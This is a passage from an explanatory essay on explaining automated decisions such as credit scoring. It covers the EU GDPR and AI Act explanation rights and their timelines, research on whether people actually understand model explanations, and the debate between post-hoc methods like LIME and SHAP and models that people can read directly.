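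This procedure can also partly solve the problem of verification. An official with the formula can recalculate the score and compare it with the explanation. For a neural network, the official could rerun the applicant's file with fewer cash withdrawals, as the second bank's analyst did. That would expose a false explanation even though the applicant never saw the network. But the authority would need the time and skill to do this, and CK's experience with a €10 contract suggests that few people would persist long enough to learn the result.

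### Explanations for contesting a decision

The Court values explanations because people need them to exercise other rights, including the rights to correct their data, object to its use and claim compensation. This reasoning does not depend on trust, since an explanation can help people exercise these rights even if their trust in the system falls.

If Dun & Bradstreet told CK that her address had lowered her score, she might trust the company less, particularly if she thought her neighbours' debts should not count against her. But she could then point out that she had moved, or argue that an address is a poor guide to whether someone will pay a phone bill, which is what the Court wanted an explanation to make possible. A friendly but false letter that persuaded her to accept the refusal would have raised her trust and defeated the purpose of the right.

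Contesting a decision can take more than an explanation. According to SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026), three researchers in Germany have shown that the most popular explanation methods cannot, for mathematical reasons, reveal whether a decision was wrong. The second bank's applicant faces a version of this problem. Knowing that cash withdrawals led to the refusal, the applicant can dispute the number of withdrawals in the file, but arguing that withdrawals are a bad predictor of unpaid loans requires data on many borrowers, which an audit might provide. Article 22 guarantees the applicant a chance to contest the refusal, but it does not guarantee a loan, even if the applicant makes a good case.

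### The AI Act's duties

The GDPR right covers only decisions that software makes alone or nearly alone. If a loan officer seriously considers each application and treats the network's output as one piece of advice, the applicant may have no right to an explanation under Article 15(1)(h). The AI Act addresses such cases. It divides duties between the provider, who develops a system or has it developed, and the deployer, who uses it. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for the uses listed in its Annex III, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and assessing people's creditworthiness.

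Article 13 requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Providers must also supply instructions that describe the system's capabilities, limitations and accuracy. A software company that sold the second bank its network would have to give this information to the bank, but not to the applicant.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, and disregard or override that output. They should also remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as a "possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Nothing in the article implies that an explanation will prevent this bias. The legislators evidently wanted loan officers to be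 able to refuse the system's advice rather than simply trust it more, an aim close to DARPA's "appropriate" trust.

Article 86 applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. That person has a right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The anonymous guide *EU AI Act Article 86* notes that the deployer owes this explanation even if a human took part in the decision, and that the provider does not have to answer such requests. The right does not cover safety components of critical infrastructure, such as road traffic or the water supply.

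Article 86 applies only to the extent that EU law does not already provide the same right, so the guide slightly overstates its reach by calling it cumulative with Article 22 of the GDPR. After the Dun & Bradstreet judgment, Article 86 will probably matter most where a human makes the final decision.

It may also require less than the Court did. The second bank could explain that its network had rated the applicant a high risk, and that a loan officer had refused the loan because of that rating and the applicant's modest income. This explains the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not why the network produced the rating. A court might still read "meaningful" as the Court of Justice did in CK's case and require an explanation of the rating as well.

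### The 2026 delay

These duties were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026. On 24 July, the EU published the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which changed the timetable. It did so because, according to its preamble, the technical standards that companies need to demonstrate compliance were late and national authorities were not ready. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley.

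The Act became generally applicable on 2 August. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the rules on classifying high-risk systems and the obligations of their providers and deployers will not apply to Annex III systems until 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, they will not apply until August 2028. The delay covers Articles 13 and 14.

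The amended Article 113, which sets the dates, postpones the first three sections of Chapter III of the Act, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. An applicant could therefore argue that the right has existed since August 2026, because Annex III already lists credit scoring and the legislators could have postponed Article 86 too. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the EU postponed Article 6, which makes Annex III systems high-risk.

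The right is in force but probably applies to no AI system before December 2027. The list in Annex III cannot replace the missing classification of high-risk systems, because Article 6 exempts some of the listed systems, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task. Deployers may also lack the information they need to give a good explanation until Article 13 requires providers to supply it.

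Some applicants may have to wait longer. Cooley reports that companies can keep supplying a type of system that was on the market before the deadline without new obligations, as long as they do not materially change its design. The Act's exemption covers deployers as well as providers, so it could affect Article 86 too. If the second bank's network is in use by then and its design stays the same, an applicant might never get to use the new right against it.

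| Provision | Who owes the duty | To whom | What they owe | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | The person whose data it uses | An intelligible explanation of the procedure actually applied | Since May 2018 |
| GDPR Article 22(3) | Controller | The person subject to the decision | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | An interpretable system with instructions for use | From December 2027 for Annex III systems |
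| AI Act Article 14 | Provider | The people who oversee the system | A design that lets them understand, question and override it | From December 2027 for Annex III systems |
| AI Act Article 86 | Deployer | The person affected | An explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision | Formally since August 2026, but probably without effect until December 2027 |

The amendment did not change the GDPR, but in November 2025 the European Commission also proposed rewording the GDPR's Article 22. The article would list the conditions under which companies may make fully automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. Such a decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would make it easier for a bank to justify refusing loans automatically, but applicants would keep the right to contest a refusal.

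### Two references from Bulgaria

The Sofia District Court asked the Court of Justice about Article 86 long before the article could apply. In the first case, the telecoms company Yettel Bulgaria sued a customer for unpaid bills. The customer argued that the company's automatic calculation of fees fell under Article 86, as Inside Global Tech reported in *CJEU receives questions on the AI Act relating to automated decision making* (2025). The official notice, *Case C-806/24, YETTEL BULGARIA* (2025), lists 17 questions, including whether customers have a right to know which algorithm produces their invoices and what goes into it, and whether a judge may demand the source code.

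The case is a poor test of the right, since Annex III does not list phone bills. The Sofia court sent further questions in the same dispute in July 2025, and the Court of Justice rejected them that December in *Case C-502/25, YETTEL BULGARIA II* (2026) because the Bulgarian judges had not supplied enough information. In May 2026, *First EU AI Act cases in front of the courts* (Smith, 2026) still described the original reference as one for the judges to decide. Smith thought it could not yet succeed under Article 86 and had problems besides its timing.

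Smith made the same prediction about the second case, C-245/25, which EU Law Radar lists as pending. In this dispute between two insurers, DZI and Lev Ins, a court expert wrote a report using software. The expert adapted the program to European standards and checked its calculations against his own professional knowledge. The Sofia court asks whether this check satisfies the right to an explanation, or whether the expert must fully explain the algorithm. It also asks whether it may request an interpretation of rules that do not apply yet.

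According to EU Law Radar, courts could hardly use commercial software if the expert had to disclose the whole algorithm, because its makers would not agree to publish it, but if the expert does not have to, the software licence determines how much anyone can explain. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment, although it concerned a different law, suggests that the maker could show the algorithm to the judge in confidence and the parties could receive a shorter explanation of how the software reached its figures. Under that approach, the expert's assurance would not be enough, because he can confirm that a result looks right without knowing how the program arrived at it.

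## What it means for a person to understand a model

The EU's ethics guidelines require that people be able to understand and trace a system's decisions, and the Court of Justice requires explanations that people find intelligible. Neither provides a way to check whether someone has understood. Researchers have proposed several, and most involve asking people to predict what the model will do. Someone who understands a model should be able to do this at least some of the time, and experiments show that people who only feel they understand it often predict badly.

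### Three senses of transparency

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) distinguishes three ways a model can be transparent to a person. Simulatability means that the person can take in the whole model at once and, given an input, work through every calculation in a reasonable time. Decomposability means that each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. Algorithmic transparency means that people understand the training procedure, for instance well enough to prove that it will arrive at a single solution.

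The first bank's formula does well on all three, while the second bank's network does badly. An applicant can work out the score of 25 on paper, the 15 points for a missed payment have an obvious meaning, and mathematicians understand how to fit a weighted sum to data. To reproduce a single refusal by the network, a clerk who did one multiplication per second would need about 15 days without a break, and the individual weights would mean nothing to the clerk. Lipton also notes that no one can guarantee in advance that the methods for training deep networks will work on a new problem.

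A model can also be transparent in one sense and opaque in another. In a weighted sum of 300 features, every weight may have a clear meaning, but nobody can keep the whole sum in mind. Lipton denies that weighted sums, lists of rules and decision trees are interpretable by nature, since a very large one can be less transparent than a compact neural network. A decision tree sends each case through a series of questions, so a loan officer might easily follow one applicant's path through a tree that is far too big to read as a whole, and understand that decision without understanding the model.

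A person can see from a weight how a model uses a feature and still draw the wrong conclusion about the feature itself. Lipton gives the example of a model of flu risk in which vaccination may seem to raise or lower the risk, depending on whether the model also includes signs of old age or a weak immune system.

### How to test understanding

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) write that researchers used to judge interpretability by a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". They propose three levels of evaluation instead. At the most demanding level, experts do their real work with the system, and researchers measure whether the explanations help, for example by letting loan officers catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim also recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones that people have written.

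Such experiments are expensive, so at the next level lay people do a simplified task. The cheapest level involves no people. Researchers pick a measurable stand-in for understanding, such as the number of features in a model, and try to improve it. This makes sense only if earlier experiments have shown that the stand-in correlates with human understanding. A bank that cut its network from 300 features to 100 would improve the measure, but its applicants might understand the network no better than before.

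Simulation tests belong to the middle level. In a forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and must predict the output. In a counterfactual simulation, they receive an input, its output and an explanation, and must say what change would produce a different output. Later researchers usually make the change themselves and ask people to predict the result. An applicant who has the first bank's formula could pass either test.

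### Why this rather than that

People who ask for an explanation rarely want to simulate the model. Tim Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reviews what philosophers, psychologists and cognitive scientists know about everyday explanation. One of its main findings is that explanations are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, often without naming the other.

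Suppose the refused applicant's neighbour also earns €40,000, has never missed a payment and gets a loan from the first bank. "Why did you refuse me?" could mean "Why did you refuse me rather than approve me?" The bank could then truthfully mention either the missed payment or the income, since changing either would have led to approval. But if the applicant means "Why me rather than my neighbour?", only the missed payment answers the question, because their incomes are the same.

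Miller also found that explanations are selected and social. People rarely expect the complete cause of an event. They accept a few causes, which they choose in a biased way, and a good explainer considers what the listener already believes. This makes complex models easier to explain. In *Explainable AI* (2017), Miller, Piers Howe and Liz Sonenberg point out that a contrastive question is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes, because the explainer only has to know the difference between two cases.

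*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) cites the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben, who doubts that all causal explanations are contrastive and thinks traditional theories could handle the ones that are. His objection hardly affects the practical advice. However, Miller's findings describe what people ask for and accept, and a person can be satisfied with an answer that does not help them predict the model's other decisions. The applicant who hears about the missed payment may understand this refusal but still not know what the bank would decide for someone with an income of €45,000 and two missed payments.

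### The feeling of understanding

Understanding one output is different from understanding the model, and people can feel that they understand when they understand neither. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil called this feeling the illusion of explanatory depth. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes their procedure. Participants rated on a seven-point scale how well they understood 48 items, such as zippers and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of them worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's account and rated their understanding again.

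People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain it. They had overestimated their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of capital cities, film plots or recipes. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* discusses one possible reason, which is that people mistake knowing how to operate a device for knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. A loan officer who uses a scoring program every day could easily make the same mistake.

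Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the illusion of explanatory depth in explanations of AI. They asked 40 people in supervised sessions and 107 online workers to act as private lenders. A model of 100 decision trees used seven features to predict each borrower's risk of missing a repayment. The explanations were feature attributions calculated with SHAP, a widely used method. Each attribution showed how many percentage points a feature had added to or subtracted from an average risk of 32%. Participants could sort the cases, view new ones and test invented borrowers.

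The online workers rated their understanding at 4.33 out of 7 on average before seeing any explanation, and at 4.75 afterwards. They then described the model in writing and answered eight test questions about its predictions. They got 2.66 right on average, while guessing would have averaged 1.86. After they saw their results, their average rating dropped to 3.64, below where it had started. The supervised participants did slightly better on the test, averaging 2.85 correct answers. Their average rating had fallen from 4.60 to 3.95 before the test, when they tried to describe the model.

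The online ratings fell significantly only after people saw their scores, so the drop may partly reflect disappointment at a bad result. Chromik and colleagues also did not test people before giving them the explanations, so the study cannot measure how much the explanations improved their predictions. It does show that ratings are a poor substitute for a test, but researchers continue to use them. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), participants reported understanding a system better when a language model had added a written explanation to the charts, which shows only that they felt better informed.

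### Eight features are already too many

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people can simulate a model that they can read. They recruited 1,250 Americans online to estimate what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. About 1,000 of them had the help of a model, which used either two features or eight, and which they could either see or not see. The visible two-feature model was a short formula:

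Price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

All participants saw the same facts about each apartment, and the two models made the same rounded predictions for the ordinary apartments, so only the presentation differed. After ten practice apartments, participants had to guess the model's prediction for each new apartment before seeing the prediction.

As Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had expected, people who could see the two-feature formula came closest to the model's predictions. But those who could see the eight-feature formula did worse than the other groups, including two that saw no formula. Both results recurred when 750 new participants did the task with prices scaled down to a tenth. The researchers had not planned the analysis that produced the eight-feature result, but it fits Lipton's argument that a model's size matters more than its type. Eight features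 is also far fewer than the 300 in the second bank's network. Participants who saw a formula could have calculated every prediction exactly with pen and paper, so their errors probably reflect how much arithmetic people are willing to do.

One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model greatly overpriced it at about $1.5 million. People who could not see the model guessed that its prediction would be lower, apparently because they assumed it would account for the strange layout. They were wrong about the model, although a lower price would have been sensible. People who could see the model were less likely to correct its price. Predicting a model's output is evidently a different skill from recognizing when the model is wrong.

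### Explanations that help people predict

The second bank's network is too large for anyone to read, so its users would depend on explanations from a separate method. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) measured whether five such methods help people predict a model's outputs. The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. One neural network judged whether film reviews were positive, and another used census data to judge whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

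Hase and Bansal had participants predict the network's outputs, then see explanations and predict again. They fixed some flaws in earlier experiments. In the forward test, they explained different cases from the ones participants had to predict, because an explanation can reveal the network's output. They also chose cases so that the network was wrong as often as right, so participants could not succeed by just giving the correct answer.

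Without explanations, people were right about 63% of the time for reviews and 71% for incomes. A method called LIME, which approximates the network near one case with a short weighted sum, raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points, with a margin of error of 9. Explanations that showed a similar known example raised accuracy on counterfactual questions by 9.5 points, with a margin of 8.6. Neither the other methods nor a combination of all the methods had a clear effect. Hase and Bansal report 20 overlapping comparisons, and we would expect one to look significant by chance, so even the two positive results are fairly weak evidence. The study also had so few participants that it may have missed real effects.

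In one of their failures, the network rated a review as positive, and a method called Anchor gave the presence of the word "bittersweet" as the condition for this. The altered review had "teary" in place of "bittersweet" and two other changed words, and the network rated it as negative. The explanation may have been correct when "bittersweet" was present, but it did not cover what would happen without the word.

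Participants also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for the output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that these ratings predicted correct answers. A rise from 4 to 5 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of somewhere between −3 and +5 percentage points.

Two experiments suggest that an explanation's form matters as well as its correctness. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave people artificial feature attributions that were correct to different degrees. Moderately incorrect attributions made people's predictions less accurate, but reducing correctness further made little difference, and only some participants did well even with fully correct attributions. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared counterfactual explanations that gave single values with ones that gave intervals. Only those with intervals improved understanding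 significantly compared with no explanation. So a counterfactual explanation with a single alternative value, which might satisfy the Court of Justice, may teach people little about the model.

### Language models as explainers and as test subjects

Language models can fluently explain their own answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had 28 volunteers predict how GPT-4 would answer a yes-or-no question after seeing its answer to a related one. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of that first answer, their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Some abandoned a correct guess because the explanation included a plausible detail that had no bearing on the next answer. Hong and Roth conclude that the explanations help people, which is true on average, but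 the explanations raised confidence far out of proportion to accuracy.

Since experiments with people are slow, many researchers now let other language models do the predicting. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, did this for 18 models and 7,000 pairs of similar cases, such as two patients who differ in age. They calculated how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

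Gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 80% with it, the gain is a third, because its errors fall from 30% to 20%. Mayne and colleagues found gains between 11% and 37%. However, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 answered that a car should stay on course and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it answered that the car should swerve into the men.

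How much explanations help with prediction may depend on the task. Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks*, found that explanations helped predict news summaries but left much room for improvement with medical suggestions. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), the explanations of two untrained models did not help any of the five predictors. After training, the explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained confident, specific claims that were often false.

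It is also doubtful whether a language model can stand in for a person in these tests. A strong model may predict another model's answer without using the explanation, a problem that *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) examines. In Hong and Roth's study, the model used as a judge matched the human volunteers' yes-or-no predictions only about 60% of the time. The results of Mayne and colleagues are good evidence that explanations contain information about a model's behaviour, but they don't show whether a loan applicant could extract it. The results from tests with people are much less encouraging so far.

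### Whether a partly false account can give understanding

An explanation short enough for people to use will usually leave out much of what a large model does and get some of the rest wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether it can still give real understanding. Those who think it can give understanding often use examples from science, such as the ideal gas law, which treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract one another. Both assumptions are false, yet someone who has learned the law understands why the pressure in a sealed can rises when the can gets hot.

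*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) argues that explanations of opaque models can help scientists understand the phenomenon a model describes, if researchers constrain those explanations properly. It compares them to the reasons human experts give for intuitive judgements, which are often useful even though experts cannot observe all of their own thinking.

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020), the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that in a scientific explanation, both the thing explained and the reason given must be true. He thinks current explanations of AI are too different from scientific ones to produce understanding in the same way. He still wants researchers to study understanding directly, and he is willing to relax the demand for truth there. Rudin is stricter and warns that approximate explanations can mislead people about what a model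 computes.

The comparison with gases is only partly convincing. Physicists know which assumptions of the gas law are false and that they begin to matter at high pressure. Someone reading a refusal letter usually doesn't know what it leaves out or when that would matter. Their purposes also differ. A scientist can check an idea from an explanation against the world, so the explanation can be useful even if it describes the model badly. But the applicant wants to know about the bank's model itself, so a false account of it is little use.

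An explanation can be incomplete and still be useful. Heck (2026) argues in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding* that all scientific explanations are incomplete, and that scientists can guard against illusions of understanding by treating explanations as provisional and testing them in ways they might fail. The same approach works for the second bank. A letter that mentions the cash withdrawals and omits 290 minor factors could still pass such a test if it helped people predict the network's decisions about other applicants.

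## Intrinsic and post-hoc explanations

The first bank can read its reasons directly from its formula, but the second needs a separate analysis of its network to write a letter about cash withdrawals. Researchers call the formula an intrinsic explanation and the result of the analysis a post-hoc explanation. Rudin argues that decisions with serious consequences should rely on models that people can read. How far that is possible depends largely on how much accuracy such models lose.

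### What the distinction covers

An intrinsic explanation is the model itself, when it is simple enough for people to read directly. What they read must be the calculation that produces the output, and they must be able to follow it. A post-hoc explanation comes from a separate step, carried out after the model is trained. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that post-hoc methods only approximate a model and may not reflect how it reached a decision. A post-hoc explanation can still be correct, since the term describes only where the explanation comes from.

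This distinction is easy to confuse with the one between global and local explanations. A global explanation describes how a model behaves in general, while a local one concerns a single output. The first bank's formula is global and the sum for the refused applicant is local, but both are intrinsic. Post-hoc explanations can also be either. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring, 2025) gives the global example of partial dependence plots, which chart how a model's output changes, on average, as one feature changes.

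Post-hoc methods also differ in which models they work on. A saliency map highlights the parts of a picture that most influenced the output. It is model-specific because it needs a model with gradients, such as a neural network. Gradients measure how the output responds to tiny changes in the input. A model-agnostic method only requires someone to submit inputs and record outputs, so an outsider could use one on a secret model if the owner accepted test cases.

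### Models that people can read

Suppose the first bank's average applicant earns €50,000 and has missed 0.4 payments, which gives an average score of 20 + 25 − 6 = 39. The refused applicant earns €40,000, has missed one payment and scores 25. To divide the difference between the two features, multiply each weight by the applicant's distance from the average:

Income: 0.5 × (40 − 50) = −5

Missed payments: −15 × (1 − 0.4) = −9

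The applicant loses 5 points for income and 9 for missed payments, and 39 − 5 − 9 = 25. The 5 and the 9 are feature attributions, and anyone who has the formula and the averages can calculate them. But they are easy to misread. Clearing the missed payment would add 15 points, not 9, because the 9 is measured against an average of 0.4 missed payments, which no real applicant has.

A formula like this stays readable only if it is short. Rudin describes scoring systems that a computer learns from data but that look as if a person wrote them. One predicts whether someone will be arrested within three years of leaving prison. It has five items, each worth one point or minus one. With no prior arrests, a 22-year-old gets one point for age, which corresponds to a risk of 50%, and a 45-year-old gets minus one, which corresponds to a risk of 11.9%.

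To find short models, the computer minimises a sum of two terms:

Share of training cases the model gets wrong + λ × size of the model

A model's size may be the number of rules or non-zero weights it has. If the penalty λ for each rule is 0.01, the computer adds a rule only if it reduces the error by at least one percentage point. The CORELS algorithm used this approach to find three rules for predicting arrest within two years. They predict an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of the much longer COMPAS model.

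Decision trees have to be small for the same reason. In their comparison of readable models, Billa and colleagues allowed at most six questions in a row, because deeper trees typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. Six yes-or-no questions lead to at most 64 end points, called leaves.

Additive models are more flexible. They replace each weight with a curve and add up the results:

Score = constant + f₁(income) + f₂(missed payments) + …

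The bank could then let an extra €1,000 matter a lot at low incomes and hardly at all at high ones, and print each curve on a page. Some additive models also include terms for pairs of features, which appear as contour maps. But Koike (2026), in *BAM*, objects that the learned curves and maps are often too irregular to check against expert knowledge. Koike therefore allows only smooth hills and valleys. One such model, trained on data about Titanic passengers, adds three terms to a constant. For one passenger the total is about −1.92, or a 13% chance of survival. Nearly all of the total comes from the term for age and class, which lowers the score of adults in third class, and a historian could easily check that.

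### Explaining a model from the outside

Suppose a third bank uses an opaque model and approves scores of 30 or more. It refuses the same applicant. An analyst who cannot read the model reruns the file with a different income, a different number of missed payments, or both, and leaves everything else unchanged:

| | No missed payments | One missed payment |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €50,000 | 40 | 30 |
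| Income of €40,000 | 34 | 14 |

A popular method for such cases is LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* It makes many altered copies of one input, records the black box's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Formally, the explanation of an input *x* is

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)]

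Here *f* is the black box, and *g* is a candidate from a family *G* of simple models, such as weighted sums. The proximity measure πₓ weights each copy. *L* adds up the squared differences between the outputs of *f* and *g*, each multiplied by its copy's weight, and Ω penalizes complexity. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues limit the number of features *g* may use.

The third bank's table is small enough to do this by hand. If all four versions of the file count equally, the best weighted sum starts at 42.5 and subtracts 11 for the low income and 15 for the missed payment. It gives the applicant 16.5 points instead of the true 14. The analyst might instead ignore the version with neither fault, because it is the least like the applicant's file. The best sum then starts at 50 and subtracts 16 and 20, which gives exactly 14. The missed payment therefore lowers the score by 15 or 20 points,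 depending on which files count as near.

Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide credit without a measure of nearness. The analyst starts from a reference applicant, here one who earns €50,000 and has missed no payments, and changes the features one at a time until the file matches the real applicant's. The effect of a change can depend on the order, so the method averages over all orders. With *F* as the set of features and *v(S)* as the score when only the features in *S* have the real applicant's values, the share of feature *i* is

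φᵢ = Σ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over all sets *S* that do not contain *i*. With two features, each order counts for half:

Income: ½ × [(34 − 40) + (14 − 30)] = ½ × (−6 − 16) = −11

Missed payment: ½ × [(30 − 40) + (14 − 34)] = ½ × (−10 − 20) = −15

The shares add up to −26, the difference between 40 and 14. In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) proved that only Shapley values combine this exact sum with two other properties: a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes as much as before or more. Their method, SHAP, estimates the values instead of calculating them exactly, because 300 features have about 2 × 10⁹⁰ subsets. For a weighted sum with independent features, it gives the same −5 and −9 that we read from the first bank's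 formula.

But the shares don't show how the two faults interact. The low income alone lowers the score by 6 points and the missed payment alone by 10, but together they lower it by 26, which is 10 more than the sum. An applicant who saw only the shares might add back 11 points for a higher income or 15 for the missed payment, get 25 or 29, and conclude that the bank would refuse either way. Either change alone would lead to approval, with a score of 30 for a higher income and 34 without the missed payment. The shares would therefore mislead this applicant about what to do, even though they are correct by their own definition.

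These attributions also depend on the reference. *The Explanation Game* (2019) notes that additive attributions explain how an output differs from a reference output, typically the model's average or its output for a chosen baseline. If the third bank compares the applicant with a neighbour who also earns €40,000 but has missed no payments, income gets 0 and the missed payment gets −20. If it compares the applicant with someone who earns €50,000 and has missed one payment, income gets −16 and the missed payment gets 0. All three answers are correct, but the applicant learns very little from a letter that gives one of them without naming the reference.

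When features are related, an analyst must also choose how to fill in unknown values. If only an applicant's income is known, the analyst can calculate the score using the average number of missed payments among all applicants, or among those with that income. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two procedures agree only when the features are independent. Suppose the first bank's applicants with an income of €40,000 have missed 0.8 payments on average, and those with one missed payment earn €45,000 on average. Under the second procedure, the refused applicant's shares change from −5 and −9 to −6.75 and −7.25, although the formula has not changed. Sarpong and Commey conclude that all attribution methods depend on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes attributions should state the assumptions behind them.

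Counterfactual explanations avoid dividing credit. The two for the first bank follow from its formula, which gives a score of 30 with an income of €50,000 and 40 with no missed payment. The reruns showed that both changes also work at the third bank. Rudin argues that when several changes would work, applicants should hear about the easiest one for them, but the bank rarely knows whether someone would find it easier to save money or to get a better-paid job. The applicant may not know either, and may discover only later how hard it is to get a raise.

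### The case for using only readable models

Rudin thinks organisations should stop explaining black boxes after the fact when the stakes are high and use readable models from the start. Her argument has roughly five premises:

1. In high-stakes decisions, people need to know what the model actually computes.
2. Post-hoc explanations of a black box cannot reliably tell them.
3. A readable model shows what it computes without a separate explanation.
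4. For most of these decisions, a readable model can be about as accurate as a black box.
5. Building one costs less than the harm that a flawed model can do.

People need to know the calculation partly because they often have information that the model lacks. Suppose a relative offers to guarantee the refused applicant's loan. An officer at the first bank can see that the formula ignores guarantors and that the applicant is 5 points short, and can judge whether the guarantee makes up for the missing points. An officer at the second bank cannot easily tell whether any of the 300 features already reflects the relative's support.

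The premise about post-hoc explanations is more controversial. Rudin writes that such explanations "must be wrong". If an explanation matched the black box in every case, the bank could use the explanation and discard the black box. If it matched in only 90% of cases, it would be wrong in the other 10%, and nobody would know which ones. This is a strong objection to explanations that stand in for the whole model, but it does not apply to every true statement about a model. For example, it is true that the third bank's model would have approved the applicant if their income had been €50,000, even though the bank could not replace its model with that statement. Experiments are needed to determine how often the usual methods describe a model incorrectly.

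Hatherley and colleagues accept that post-hoc explanations are approximate but defend them anyway, partly by comparing them to explanations from human experts. They also cite an experiment in which radiologists' accuracy at finding lung lesions in X-rays was 4.7 percentage points higher when the AI highlighted the relevant areas than when it gave only its output. This result is a good reason to add explanations to a black box that a hospital already uses. However, the experiment compared the same black box with and without explanations, so it does not show that the hospital should prefer a black box to a readable model.

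Post-hoc explanations can also reveal that a model is bad. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on held-out data. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers and had nothing to do with religion. A developer can use this information to clean the data and retrain the model, but Rudin is mainly worried about people such as defendants and loan applicants, who can't.

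Rudin concedes that finding the best short model is computationally hard, that experts have to decide what counts as readable in their field, and that many organisations lack the necessary staff. CORELS solved the Broward County problem in under a minute, but Billa and colleagues found that methods which search explicitly for small models take significantly longer to train. The extra training time matters little to a lender that trains a model once and then uses it to make thousands of decisions.

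Rudin suggests a legal ban on using black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. Her weaker proposal would require anyone who introduces a black box to report how accurate readable models are on the same task. She also allows that some applications may need a black box, though she had not yet found one among high-stakes decisions. A later survey by Rudin and colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), keeps this qualification by recommending readable models for high-stakes decisions "if possible".

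### How much accuracy readable models lose

The argument depends heavily on the premise that readable models don't make many more mistakes than opaque ones. If they did, a bank or hospital could reasonably accept some opacity to avoid those mistakes.

Credit scoring provides some of the best evidence for Rudin's view. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Rudin reports that readable models performed as well as the black boxes, and an additive model by her own team won a prize. She expects such results more generally because, when many different models have nearly the best accuracy, at least one is likely to be simple. This seems plausible for loans, where illness or unemployment can upset any prediction and several models may do about equally well. It is less obvious for tasks on which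 the best models are almost perfect, because fewer models come close to them.

Newer results on tabular data (rows and columns, like the bank's files) mostly support her, but the type of readable model matters a lot. *XNNTab* (2025) compares models on seven datasets by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. On one dataset, logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability, scored 0.701, and XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees, scored 0.716. On another, logistic regression scored 0.358 and XGBoost 0.974, while a single decision tree scored 0.932 and the neural network that the paper presents as interpretable scored 0.955.

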